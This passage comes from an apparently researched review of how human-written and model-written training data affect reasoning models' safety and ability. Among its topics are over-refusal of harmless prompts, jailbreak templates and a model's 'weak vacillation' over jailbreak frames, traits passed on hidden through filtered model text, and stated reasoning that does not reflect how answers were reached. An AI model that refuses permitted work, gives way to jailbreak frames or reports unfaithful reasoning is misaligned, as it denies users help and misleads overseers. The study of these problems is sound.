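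A different team got less favourable results for ThinkSafe. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained R1-Distill 7B on each kind of data. The model gave safe replies to 92.0 per cent of harmful prompts after STAR-1 and 70.4 per cent after ThinkSafe, but it also refused 29.2 per cent of harmless prompts after STAR-1, compared with 4.2 per cent after ThinkSafe. Reasoning accuracy was slightly higher with STAR-1, at 66.3 against 64.8 per cent. This model had learned to reason from R1's output, so the R1-written text in STAR-1 was familiar to it. On Qwen3 1.7B, which has a different training history, ThinkSafe preserved reasoning better.

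Outside text can even improve general ability if the model has a lot to learn. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, started from base models instead of finished reasoning models. They fine-tuned them on about 10,000 examples, with reasoning traces written either by the model itself or by Claude Sonnet 4.6. With equal numbers of safety and general examples, the results were:

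| Base model | Harmful compliance, own traces | Harmful compliance, Claude's traces | General ability, own traces | General ability, Claude's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.2% | 17.2% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.8% | 22.8% | 65.6% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.6% | 10.5% | 73.6% | 78.3% |

Models fine-tuned on Claude's traces had higher general ability at every size than those fine-tuned on their own, but neither group was consistently safer. The results changed when Zhao and colleagues added an earlier stage of training on a much larger corpus, written by either the model or Claude. After the same kind of fine-tuning, models that had started with their own text complied with harmful requests less often at all three sizes than those that had started with Claude's (3.4 against 5.8 per cent for the largest). The model was given a reference answer as it wrote, so its text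 wasn't entirely its own work.

The same trade-off presumably applies to human-written answers. Training on unfamiliar text can disrupt a finished reasoning model's abilities, whereas a base model may gain more from a good teacher than it loses. People who want to add human-written answers to a current assistant's training are mostly working with a finished model.

### Instructions to the author

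Zhang and colleagues found that the instructions given to an author can matter more than who the author is. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates, asked DeepSeek-R1 to respond, and kept 1,000 responses that a classifier judged safe. They added 100 harmless questions and trained four reasoning models on the combined set. Then they repeated the experiment with different kinds of answer. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded across plain harmful questions and two kinds of jailbreak.

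| Safe answers in training | R1-Distill 7B | R1-Distill 8B | Qwen3 14B | R1-Distill 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| R1, no special instructions | 38.0% | 36.0% | 58.0% | 31.3% |
| R1, instructed to assess risk and refuse at once | 6.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o, short reasoning about safety | 7.3% | 6.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Fixed refusal, no reasoning | 63.3% | 34.7% | 1.3% | 26.7% |

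Copying R1's safe responses directly made attacks succeed considerably less often on every model except Qwen3 14B, though they still succeeded about a third of the time on those models. Zhang and colleagues say this copying fails to improve safety significantly, which is true of Qwen3 14B but too strong for the others.

The main cause was a habit the researchers call weak vacillation. R1 would reject the harmful core of a request but hesitate over its harmless-looking frame, for example, over whether to play the character a jailbreak asked for. The classifier let these responses through because they contained nothing harmful, and filtering doubled their share of the data from 33 to 66 per cent. When the researchers removed R1's other bad habits but left this one, attacks succeeded as often as before. Removing it as well cut the success rate from 45 to 21 per cent.

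The researchers also varied which model wrote the safe answers while keeping the type of instruction the same. With no special instructions, the success rate in R1-Distill 7B was 38.0 per cent with R1's answers and 30.0 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. With the improved instructions, the rates were 6.7 and 14.7 per cent. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the writer of short reasoning raised the rate from 7.3 to 14.7 per cent. Changing the writer moved the rate by seven or eight percentage points, while changing the instructions moved it by 15 to 31.

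This complicates the idea of asking scholars to write out their reasoning in detail. Honest reasoning about a hard case often includes hesitation, and a thoughtful person might consider whether a fictional frame makes a request acceptable. Such reasoning could be valuable on a real dilemma but could also teach a model to waver when someone uses the same frame as a trick. R1 mostly avoided this problem when its instructions warned about it, and human writers might too.

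The safety tax seems more likely to come from the lack of reasoning in the training answers than from their outside authorship, at least at the moderate learning rate that Zhang and colleagues used. Training on fixed refusals, which contain no reasoning, made Qwen3 14B very safe but lowered its score on a programming test from 63.9 to 25.9 per cent. R1-Distill 32B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 92.2 to 52.2 per cent. Training on GPT-4o's short reasoning never lowered a model's average reasoning score by more than 4.4 points, although GPT-4o was an outside author for all four models. People who write safety answers for reasoning models would probably need to write some of the reasoning too.

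### Hidden traits in model-written text

Model-written text can pass on a trait that no reader would notice in it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes picked up the teacher's fondness for cats. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also appeared in two small open models.

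If a preference for cats can pass from one model to another through numbers, a bad trait might pass through safe answers that a filter has approved. This is one of the better arguments for human authors, who share no weights with the student and so can't pass on traits this way. But Cloud and colleagues saw the effect only when teacher and student started from the same base model, so answers from an unrelated model should carry little of this risk. A model that trains on answers from an exact copy of itself also shouldn't acquire a trait it lacked, apart from whatever the prompt adds, which in ThinkSafe is a readiness to refuse. The main worry is that a developer might generate answers with a differently trained version of the same model, such as one that has picked up an unnoticed fault.

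The effect may also be narrower than it first seemed. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, and the original experiments didn't test whether safety training becomes less effective.

### How developers replaced human-written safe answers

In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI trained a model on its own revised answers instead of safe answers written by people. In a later stage, a model chose the less harmful of two answers, and these choices replaced human judgements about harm in training the reward model. Anthropic mainly compared the resulting models with ones trained on people's preference judgements. This comparison showed that a model's judgements about harm could replace those of crowdworkers. But it didn't include a copy of the model trained on human-written safe answers, so it couldn't show that self-revised answers were better.

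In 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. OpenAI's data are private, but Wang and colleagues used the same idea to build a public dataset, STAR-1. They wrote a policy for each of eight categories of harm and collected about 41,000 harmful requests, some of them written by people. GPT-4o sorted the requests into categories. DeepSeek-R1 received each request with the matching policy and wrote a reasoning trace that applied it, followed by an answer. GPT-4o then scored each result for safety, relevance to the policy and accuracy of reasoning. Only 2,368 examples, about 6 per cent, got full marks on all three, and the researchers narrowed these to a varied set of 1,000. The training examples leave out the policy, so a model trained on them has to learn to recall the relevant rules.

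STAR-1 raised the share of safe replies by an average of 40 percentage points across the five models, which shows that this kind of training can work without people writing the answers. Wang and colleagues compared it with another model-written dataset and with ordinary instruction-tuned models, but not with human answers written under the same eight policies, so the study doesn't show whether people would have written better answers.

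OpenAI has also tested written rules against human feedback. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke a policy into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology", and had a language model judge which were true of each reply. A weighted sum of these judgements became part of the reward in reinforcement learning. People labelled only 518 replies, to help tune the judge's prompts. On a measure that combines safety with usefulness, the resulting model scored 97.1, against 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback. A model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so human feedback had lowered the combined score, mainly through over-refusal. The experiment changed how OpenAI rewarded replies, so it provides little evidence about who should write demonstrations.

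Mu and colleagues explain why a company might stop paying people for safety data even if the data were good. Human labels are slow and expensive to replace when a policy changes, and detailed policies are hard to convey to annotators. In one of their experiments, some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which is useless to people elsewhere. A developer using written rules can correct such a mistake by editing a sentence, instead of having someone find and rewrite every affected human-written answer.

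## Experiments that compare human-written and model-written reasoning

Researchers have trained copies of one model on human-written and model-written solutions to the same math problems, a comparison that is missing for safe answers. It is fairly easy to do in mathematics because competition archives and school datasets already contain human solutions, and a program can check the final answer. The LessWrong proposal asks for detailed reasoning, so these results are closer to it than results on short refusals are, although none of the experiments included moral questions.

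### Fifty competition problems

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) tried to make human reasoning work as training data. They took 50 competition problems from an online forum, such as finding every whole-number solution of $x^2 + 2y^2 = z^2$. They recruited volunteers who had once competed in mathematics, including students, professors and engineers, to write solutions. These were about 3,000 tokens each, far longer than textbook solutions.

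The solutions went through four versions. For version 1, the volunteers recorded their thinking in as much detail as they could and were told not to imitate reasoning models. Version 2 divided each solution into labelled phases, with headings such as "But wait..." where an approach failed. Version 3 added simple special cases near the start, and version 4 put the steps in the order someone might discover them.

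Du and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, on each version. They trained other copies on solutions by two more Alibaba models: QwQ-32B-Preview, which reasons at length before it answers, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which doesn't. Each copy then made 64 attempts at each of 256 other competition problems. The table shows the share of all attempts that were right, and the share of problems for which the most common of the 64 answers was right.

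| Training text | Examples | Average length (tokens) | Single attempt | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, version 1 (detailed thinking) | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, version 2 (labelled phases) | 50 | 2,840 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human, version 3 (special cases) | 50 | 3,088 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human, version 4 (order of discovery) | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Version 4, edited by a model | 50 | 2,591 | 7.8% | 18.0% |
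| Version 4, edited by a model that saw sample traces | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,499 | 1,162 | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| QwQ | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |

The base model scored 5.4 per cent on single attempts when it had 20 of QwQ's traces in its prompt and no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on the human solutions did not produce a better score than this.

Du and colleagues think part of the problem is that people usually write out their reasoning after they have solved a question. Some of their informal thinking never gets written down, and they put conclusions before the steps that support them. QwQ writes as it works. For example, it might find that two angles of a triangle are equal, then that one of them equals the third, and only then conclude that the triangle is equilateral. Version 4 was meant to reproduce this order, but it scored about the same as the other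 versions. Perhaps the volunteers couldn't reconstruct thoughts they hadn't written down, or perhaps the order matters less than the researchers expected. Recording people as they think aloud would be a better test. The conversations that testingthewaters wants to record might come closer to that than essays would.

The researchers also suspect the mixture of styles. Several people wrote the solutions, and 50 examples may be too few to learn from when each author explains things differently. The voting results fit this explanation, as the model could often find the answer but did so inconsistently. After training on version 1, it was right in only 5.5 per cent of single attempts, but its most common answer was right on 15.2 per cent of problems, slightly more than after training on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's solutions. Editing by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct made the style more uniform and raised the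 score on single attempts to 7.8 or 10.0 per cent. Because the editor is a close relative of the model being trained, its edits probably also made the wording more like that model's own.

The gap between the human solutions and QwQ's is unlikely to be due to chance. With 256 test problems, a score near 19 per cent has a standard error of at most about 2.5 points, and the gap is about 14. The four human versions differ by less than 2 points, so their ranking means little. Training set size doesn't explain the gap either, because both sides had 50 examples, and only 20 of QwQ's traces were enough to give 17.1 per cent. Thousands of human solutions might do better than 50, but this experiment didn't test that.

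QwQ had more chances than the volunteers, because it attempted each problem 512 times and the researchers kept one attempt that reached the right answer at a suitable length. But when they trained the model on 50 attempts with wrong final answers, it scored 21.2 per cent, slightly more than with the right ones. Deleting QwQ's ten most frequent phrases like "but wait" lowered the score only to 18.7 per cent, which may explain why adding such phrases to the human solutions did not help.

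It is harder to rule out that QwQ's solutions worked better than human ones because QwQ and the trained model belong to the same family, since Du and colleagues tried no teacher from outside it. Family can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is just as closely related to the trained model and its solutions gave only about 12 per cent. That is still more than twice the 5 per cent from human solutions. Familiar wording might account for much of that difference, and QwQ's way of working through problems for the rest of QwQ's advantage, but this division is uncertain because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct provided more examples. Models that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces show that a Qwen model can learn to reason from an unrelated teacher, but their training used far more than 50 examples.

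A more serious doubt is that Du and colleagues chose the learning rate by testing several on QwQ's traces, then used the best one for every dataset. The rate mattered a great deal: QwQ's traces gave only 6.5 per cent at ten times the chosen rate and 8.5 per cent at a tenth of it. If human solutions work best at a different rate, the published scores understate them, possibly by a lot. The experiment is good evidence that people can't easily imitate whatever makes a reasoning trace useful, even after three revisions, but weaker evidence about the size of the gap between human and model traces. Even QwQ's traces did little to improve the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

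### The familiarity hypothesis

A study from before reasoning models existed found a similar gap on easier problems and did more to explain it. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) used five datasets in which people had written out their working, an explanation or a program. They fine-tuned two chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, on up to 1,000 of these answers at a time, then repeated the training with GPT-4's or Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to the same questions. All of these models are now obsolete, so the pattern of results matters more than the scores.

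| Task | Model trained | Untrained | Human answers | GPT-4's answers | Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | Mistral | 41.3% | 43.4% | 59.7% | 58.6% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama 2 | 35.0% | 36.4% | 42.8% | 43.3% |
| Algebra (MATH) | Mistral | 18.5% | 20.6% | 30.2% | 27.7% |
| Algebra (MATH) | Llama 2 | 12.5% | 12.6% | 15.0% | 13.7% |
| Common-sense questions (ECQA) | Mistral | 50.4% | 68.0% | 72.2% | 71.4% |
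| Common-sense questions (ECQA) | Llama 2 | 59.7% | 63.1% | 65.6% | 67.8% |
| Programming (MBPP) | Mistral | – | 27.6% | 35.4% | 37.0% |
| Programming (MBPP) | Llama 2 | – | 20.0% | 20.2% | 20.4% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Mistral | – | 32.3% | 36.6% | 37.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Llama 2 | – | 14.6% | 15.9% | 14.0% |

Training on human solutions raised Mistral's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 2 points, while training on GPT-4's raised it by 18. The gap was much smaller on common-sense questions, where human explanations gave Mistral most of the improvement that GPT-4's did. In programming, it made almost no difference who wrote Llama 2's training code. The model solved 24 of the 164 HumanEval problems after training on human programs, 26 after training on GPT-4's and 23 after training on Claude's.

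Training on the human answers also did more damage to the models' other abilities. Mistral's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 41.3 to 26.4 per cent after it trained on human algebra solutions, but rose to 55.3 per cent after it trained on GPT-4's. This resembles the safety tax, for which Xie and colleagues later proposed a similar cause. Llama 2 was one exception here. It scored 36.0 per cent on grade-school mathematics after training on human algebra solutions, compared with 35.0 after GPT-4's and 31.7 after Claude's.

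Ren and colleagues explain the pattern by familiarity, which they measure by a text's perplexity under the model before fine-tuning. They hypothesize, first, that model-written answers are more familiar to other models than human-written ones, perhaps because the models were trained on much the same text, and second, that models learn better from more familiar answers. The perplexity measurements directly supported the first part. For both models, human answers had much higher perplexity than answers from any of the four language models tested. The second part needed experiments to test other explanations, because GPT-4's answers were also more detailed than the human ones, and GPT-4 was better at mathematics than the models trained on its answers.

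To test whether GPT-4's answers worked better because they were more detailed, the researchers had GPT-4 expand the human algebra solutions into long step-by-step versions, from an average of 162 tokens to 484. Mistral's accuracy rose only from 20.6 to 22.3 per cent. GPT-4's own answers were shorter, at 329 tokens, and gave 30.2 per cent. When GPT-4 wrote its own answers in more detailed steps, accuracy fell to 23.9 per cent. Extra detail therefore did not explain the advantage of GPT-4's answers.

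Ren and colleagues then changed the wording while keeping the author and content the same. They had GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their own answers, and compared training on wording that was more and less familiar to the trained model. The more familiar wording gave better results in all 12 combinations of author, trained model and task. Mistral trained on GPT-4's algebra answers, for example, scored 30.3 per cent when their perplexity was 2.1 and 23.1 per cent when it was 4.7. The test is imperfect because a forced paraphrase may also be clumsier than the original. Familiarity also may not explain the whole gap between model-written and human-written answers. On grade-school mathematics, Mistral scored 54.7 per cent after training on the less familiar version of GPT-4's answers, still 11 points more than after training on the human solutions.

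To test whether the benefit required a stronger writer, Ren and colleagues had Mistral rewrite the human solutions in its own style and kept the rewrites that reached the right answer. Training on about 740 of these gave a score of 51.0 per cent on grade-school mathematics, compared with 43.4 per cent for all 1,000 originals. Only 240 of the algebra rewrites passed the check, and training on them gave 19.6 per cent, compared with 17.4 per cent for the 240 originals. The rewrites added no knowledge from a stronger model, so the improvement probably came from the wording. On common-sense questions, training on the rewrites scored only a point higher than training on the originals. Training on answers that Mistral had produced without seeing the human ones scored 9 points lower, because many of those answers reached the right option by bad reasoning.

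GPT-4 also corrected the errors in Mistral's own attempts while changing as little as possible. These corrected drafts were shorter than GPT-4's own answers and about as useful for training. After training on them, Mistral scored 31.4 per cent on algebra and 56.2 per cent on grade-school mathematics. The theory of compounding error supports this approach. A person could make the corrections, but Ren and colleagues tested only GPT-4.

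Newer work mostly agrees. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, replaced the original answers to 1,000 mathematics questions with GPT-4o's and saw large gains for a newer Mistral on grade-school problems and for Llama 3 8B on harder ones. They attribute the gains to better formatting and clearer working. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) discusses model-paraphrased solutions that worked better than manual ones despite containing errors. It concludes that matching the model's own distribution matters more than surface correctness.

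### Self-training

If familiar text is easier to learn from, a model's own correct solutions should be the easiest of all. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tested this at Google DeepMind with a method called ReST-EM. The model writes many solutions to each problem, and a program discards those with wrong answers. The developer fine-tunes the original model on the rest, uses the improved model to write new solutions, and repeats the process. Each round of training maximises

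$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

where $r$ is 1 if solution $y$ to problem $x$ passes the check and 0 if it fails. Failed solutions contribute nothing, so this is ordinary SFT on the correct ones. ThinkSafe later applied the same idea to safety.

Singh and colleagues used 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 introductory programming problems. On both sets, PaLM 2 models improved considerably more when trained on their own filtered solutions than on human-written ones. They also improved on related tests they hadn't trained for, including a Hungarian school-leaving examination. Part of the advantage may come from volume, since a model can supply several correct solutions to a problem that has only one human-written solution in the dataset. The gains became smaller after a couple of rounds of training, possibly because the model was overfitting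 to a small set of problems.

In self-training, a model can learn from a problem only if it solves it at least once, a limit that doesn't apply to training on human-written solutions. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, 32 attempts will produce a correct solution only about 3 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues considered giving the model the right answer and asking it to reason towards it, as an earlier method called STaR had done. In their preliminary experiments, this produced many solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning.

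### Human ideas in the model's words

Two studies from 2026 used human solutions to get past this limit. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 4,428 olympiad-level problems that had human solutions and selected those that Qwen3 4B solved in fewer than four of 16 attempts. They showed the model part of each human solution as a hint and had it solve the whole problem in its own words. They then fine-tuned the model on both these solutions and ones it had found unaided, before training it with reinforcement learning.

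Models trained this way ended with the highest scores on all three competition tests. Models trained only on their own unaided solutions improved quickly at first but ended with lower scores, and on the hardest test they did worse than models trained with reinforcement learning alone. Training directly on the human solutions gave much weaker results, both before and after reinforcement learning. The human solutions evidently contained something that the models couldn't find on their own and could use only after putting it into their own words.

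Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, attribute the difficulty to what experts leave out. A person who writes "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain" expects the reader to fill in the calculation, but a model that copies this learns to skip steps it needs. Experts also leave out their false starts and corrections.

Their method uses a frozen copy of the model as a guide that can see the expert's solution. The model proposes each token of a new solution without seeing the expert's. The guide accepts the token if it finds it probable enough, and otherwise supplies one of its own. The result mostly follows the model's usual way of working but stays close to the expert's argument. A guide that knows the destination can still force a derivation to come out right, so Mendes and colleagues also changed the loss. At each token, training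 minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M_\theta \,\|\, M_{T}) - \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M_\theta \,\|\, M_{NR})$$

Here $M_\theta$ is the model in training, $M_T$ is the guide given the full solution, $M_{NR}$ is another copy given only a list of the expert's intermediate results, and $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Minimising the difference moves the model towards the full argument and away from jumping between results.

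The researchers applied this method to two small datasets: 417 competition problems that Qwen2.5 7B had failed in all 32 attempts, with solutions from a community wiki, and 669 olympiad proofs by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The method improved the chance of at least one correct solution in 128 attempts by up to 31 per cent, while imitating the expert solutions directly did worse. On the hardest tests, a single attempt was still right only about 5 per cent of the time, so the method mainly increased the number of problems the model could sometimes solve.

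This is probably the most encouraging result in the mathematics literature for anyone who wants scholars to write about ethics. It needed fewer than 1,000 expert solutions, and the proofs, like moral arguments, had no final answer for a program to check. A developer could presumably have a model expand scholars' reasoning in the same way, with the scholars supplying the ideas and the model writing the text it trains on. But a forced step is harder to spot in an ethical argument than in a proof, and Mendes and colleagues discourage such steps by using a list of numerical and symbolic results, which an ethical argument doesn't have.

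### Web browsing, robot control and classification

Demonstrations of other kinds of task give a more mixed picture. Agents that use websites also learn better from a model's examples. Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoWeb*, collected 2,700 recordings of people carrying out tasks in a browser and 2,700 of an agent based on Google's Gemini carrying out the same tasks. They trained a model on each set and tested it on three benchmarks:

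| Source of the recordings | WebVoyager | DeepShop | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.4% | 19.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini agent | 53.0% | 24.4% | 16.8% |

Gupta and colleagues suggest that people explore unfamiliar sites and take detours, which a model trained on their recordings then copies. The Gemini agent could take more direct routes because it also read a structured description of each page, while people saw only the page itself. Each action needs a short written thought, and the researchers added these to the human recordings afterwards, so the recordings weren't entirely human-written. The researchers also kept only the agent recordings that WebVoyager's automatic judge had passed. This may have favoured the agent's recordings on that benchmark, but they also gave better results on the other two. In an experiment with larger, unequal sets, adding 28,000 human recordings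 to 106,000 synthetic ones raised the WebVoyager score only from 67.8 to 68.5 per cent and slightly lowered the Online-Mind2Web score.

In one robot-control experiment, human demonstrations worked far better than automated ones. In *SynthDemo-RL*, Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026) trained a model to control a simulated robot arm, using 50 demonstrations for each of 29 tasks. The model succeeded in 97.7 per cent of trials after learning from people who had operated the arm remotely, and in 56.7 per cent after learning from a scripted controller whose settings GPT-5.5 adjusted after failures. The researchers kept only the controller's successful attempts, so failed demonstrations can't explain the gap.

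This experiment also tests the familiarity hypothesis outside language. The scripted movements were jerkier than human ones, and the untrained model predicted them less well. For one group of tasks, Kingetsu and colleagues limited the controller's speed and rotation until its movements were as predictable to the model as human ones. Success on those tasks rose only from 55.3 to 60.2 per cent, compared with 97.8 per cent for human demonstrations, so familiarity accounted for little of the gap. Reinforcement learning helped far more, raising the overall success rate of the model trained on the scripted movements to 96.0 per cent without any human demonstrations.

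Recordings of clicks and arm movements include every action, whereas a written solution can skip steps, such as a line of algebra. The recordings also include detours, which hurt a web agent but could help a model that needs to learn how to recover from mistakes. Whether human or machine demonstrations work better for these tasks seems to depend mostly on who performs the task better. Gemini uses websites efficiently, whereas the scripted controller grasped objects from above by default, which worked poorly for some boxes.

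Human data also had an advantage in text classification, though classifiers learn from examples differently than assistants do. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to label texts by sentiment, topic or intent in 11 languages. The training texts came either from existing human-labelled datasets or from Llama 3 70B, which was first given ten human examples. With up to about 100 texts, the source made little difference to a fine-tuned classifier. With 400, human data was ahead by up to 10 points in languages with few or moderate resources, such as Welsh and Swahili, and by up to 5 points in English and German. The researchers attribute this to the greater diversity of human texts, and note that they did nothing to make Llama's more varied. In preliminary tests with small language models, whose training is closer to the SFT of an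 assistant, the two sources gave similar results.

A classifier learns only to label text, not to reproduce it, so unfamiliar wording does little harm and variety helps it recognise new cases. The prompt is the part of a demonstration that corresponds to this text. The classification results therefore support having people write varied moral questions more strongly than having them write the answers.

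## Checks on whether the learned reasoning is sound

Most experiments on human-written and model-written reasoning scored only the final answer, which a model can reach by bad reasoning. People also use "sound" to mean several different things, so whether good demonstrations make a model logically sound depends partly on the definition.

### Three meanings of sound reasoning

A model's reasoning can be sound in three senses. The weakest requires only that the final answer be correct. A stronger sense requires every written step to be true and to follow from the earlier ones, so that the steps support the answer. The third, which researchers call faithfulness, requires the written steps to reflect how the model actually reached its answer.

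*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a right answer with wrong steps. The problem asks how many ways a student can choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. The model first counts the programs with both algebra and geometry and finds three, one for each course that could fill the remaining place. It then counts the programs with English, algebra and "another math course", finds three again, and does the same starting from geometry. The total, nine, is correct. But the only other mathematics course is geometry in the second count and algebra in the third, so the model counted the same three programs three times and missed the six that contain only one mathematics course. If the student could also choose music, this method would give 12 instead of the correct 16.

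It isn't rare for a model to reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. When Chandra and colleagues read ten solutions with correct final answers from each of two models, they found fundamental flaws in four from one model and two from the other. *CHAMP* (2024), a set of competition problems, likewise reports that models got the full solution right significantly less often than the final answer, especially on yes/no questions.

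A valid argument can still be unfaithful. Suppose a model refuses to help the man find his former girlfriend only because his message contains the word "blocked", and then says it refused because turning up would frighten her. That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't predict what the model will do when the word is missing. If the model reached nine by counting the same programs three times, a trace that shows this is faithful but invalid.

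*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes the usual tests of faithfulness. Researchers ask for the answer before any reasoning, insert a mistake into the reasoning, or replace the reasoning with meaningless tokens. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on its written reasoning. The paper also describes earlier research in which hinting at a wrong answer in the prompt could change a model's answer without changing its stated reasoning.

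### Training on damaged traces

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested whether damaging the reasoning in demonstrations makes the trained model perform worse, as it should if models learn to reason from the quality of that reasoning. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 mathematics traces that QwQ had written, and on versions of those traces that they had damaged in different ways. Some changes affected the content of the steps, and others affected how the steps fitted together. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

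| Change to the training traces | Share changed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers instead of right ones | 100% | 63.1% |
| Digits replaced at random | 50% / 70% / 100% | 64.2% / 62.0% / 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 50% / 100% | 65.9% / 63.0% |
| Steps shuffled | 33% / 67% / 100% | 62.3% / 57.2% / 56.1% |
| Steps deleted | 33% / 67% / 100% | 62.3% / 53.5% / 49.5% |
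| Steps replaced with steps from other traces | 33% / 67% / 100% | 63.7% / 52.0% / 44.5% |

The untrained model's four scores average 54.2 per cent, although the paper gives 56.7. From the 54.2 baseline, training on traces with wrong answers produced about three quarters of the improvement that correct traces did. Most of the remaining difference comes from three problems in AIME, a competition test with only 30 problems. A model trained on traces with 70 per cent of their digits replaced, which can produce statements like "1+1=3", still scored well above the untrained one, and scores collapsed only when every digit was random.

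Disrupting the structure of the traces did more harm. After training on fully shuffled traces, the model had learned phrases for changing course but not when to use them, and it began more than 92 per cent of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

The deletion result matters most for human-written data. Li and colleagues deleted steps only from the exploratory part of each trace and left the worked solution at the end intact. When they deleted all the exploration, training on what remained made the model worse than it was before training. People usually publish only the worked solution, so a collection of clearly explained human solutions may be poor training data for a reasoning model even if every solution is correct.

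Li and colleagues scored only final answers, so they don't show whether the models trained on traces with damaged content wrote valid steps. But if such traces can produce most of the gain in accuracy, that gain is weak evidence that a model trained on good traces has learned to reason well.

The content of the reasoning matters once the errors are serious enough. Du and colleagues also found that traces with wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, and they suggest this is because many of the intermediate steps in those traces are sound. To test unsound steps, Chandra and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas, mixed these with its right-answer solutions, and trained Gemma 2 2B on the mixture. The small model solved 23 per cent of competition problems when none of the training solutions were flawed, 18 per cent when a quarter were,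 14 per cent when half were, and 8 per cent when all were. The flawed and unflawed solutions were about equally familiar to the small model, so familiarity can't explain the decline.

Training on correct human-written solutions gave a score of 17 per cent in the same experiment, about the same as training on a model-written set in which a quarter of the solutions were nonsense. The human solutions were less familiar to the model, and rewording them with Gemma 2 27B raised the score to 20 per cent.

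Correctness also mattered more on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Three small models solved 34 to 38 per cent of puzzles after training on traces that reached the right answer, but only 16 to 21 per cent after training on traces that reached a wrong one. Each operation in Countdown has to be exactly right, whereas an ordinary mathematics solution can contain a slip and still show a useful method.

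### Correct traces and correct answers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, measured the correctness of traces and answers separately. They used questions about a supplied text, and simple rules could produce a two-step trace that named the type of question and then quoted the relevant fact. They trained small models on correct answers with correct traces, false traces or no traces. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

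| Test | Model | No traces | Correct traces | False traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA (overlapping events) | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA (overlapping events) | Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| MARCO QA (web search questions) | Qwen3 1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO QA (web search questions) | Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI QA (short invented stories) | Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
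| bAbI QA (short invented stories) | Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Training on correct traces gave the most accurate answers on only one of the three tests, though it usually improved the traces the models wrote. On CoTemp QA, Qwen named the question type correctly 47 per cent of the time after training on correct traces and 20 per cent after training on false ones. It found the right fact 79 per cent of the time after correct traces and 57 per cent after false ones. The models had learned to write better steps, but their answers didn't reliably depend on those steps.

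One task was to name where else a man worked while he was employed at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The Llama model trained on false traces cited a job at an air force college in 1959, then gave the correct answer, the History Museum of Armenia. The fact it cited can't have led to that answer, so the trace was neither valid nor faithful.

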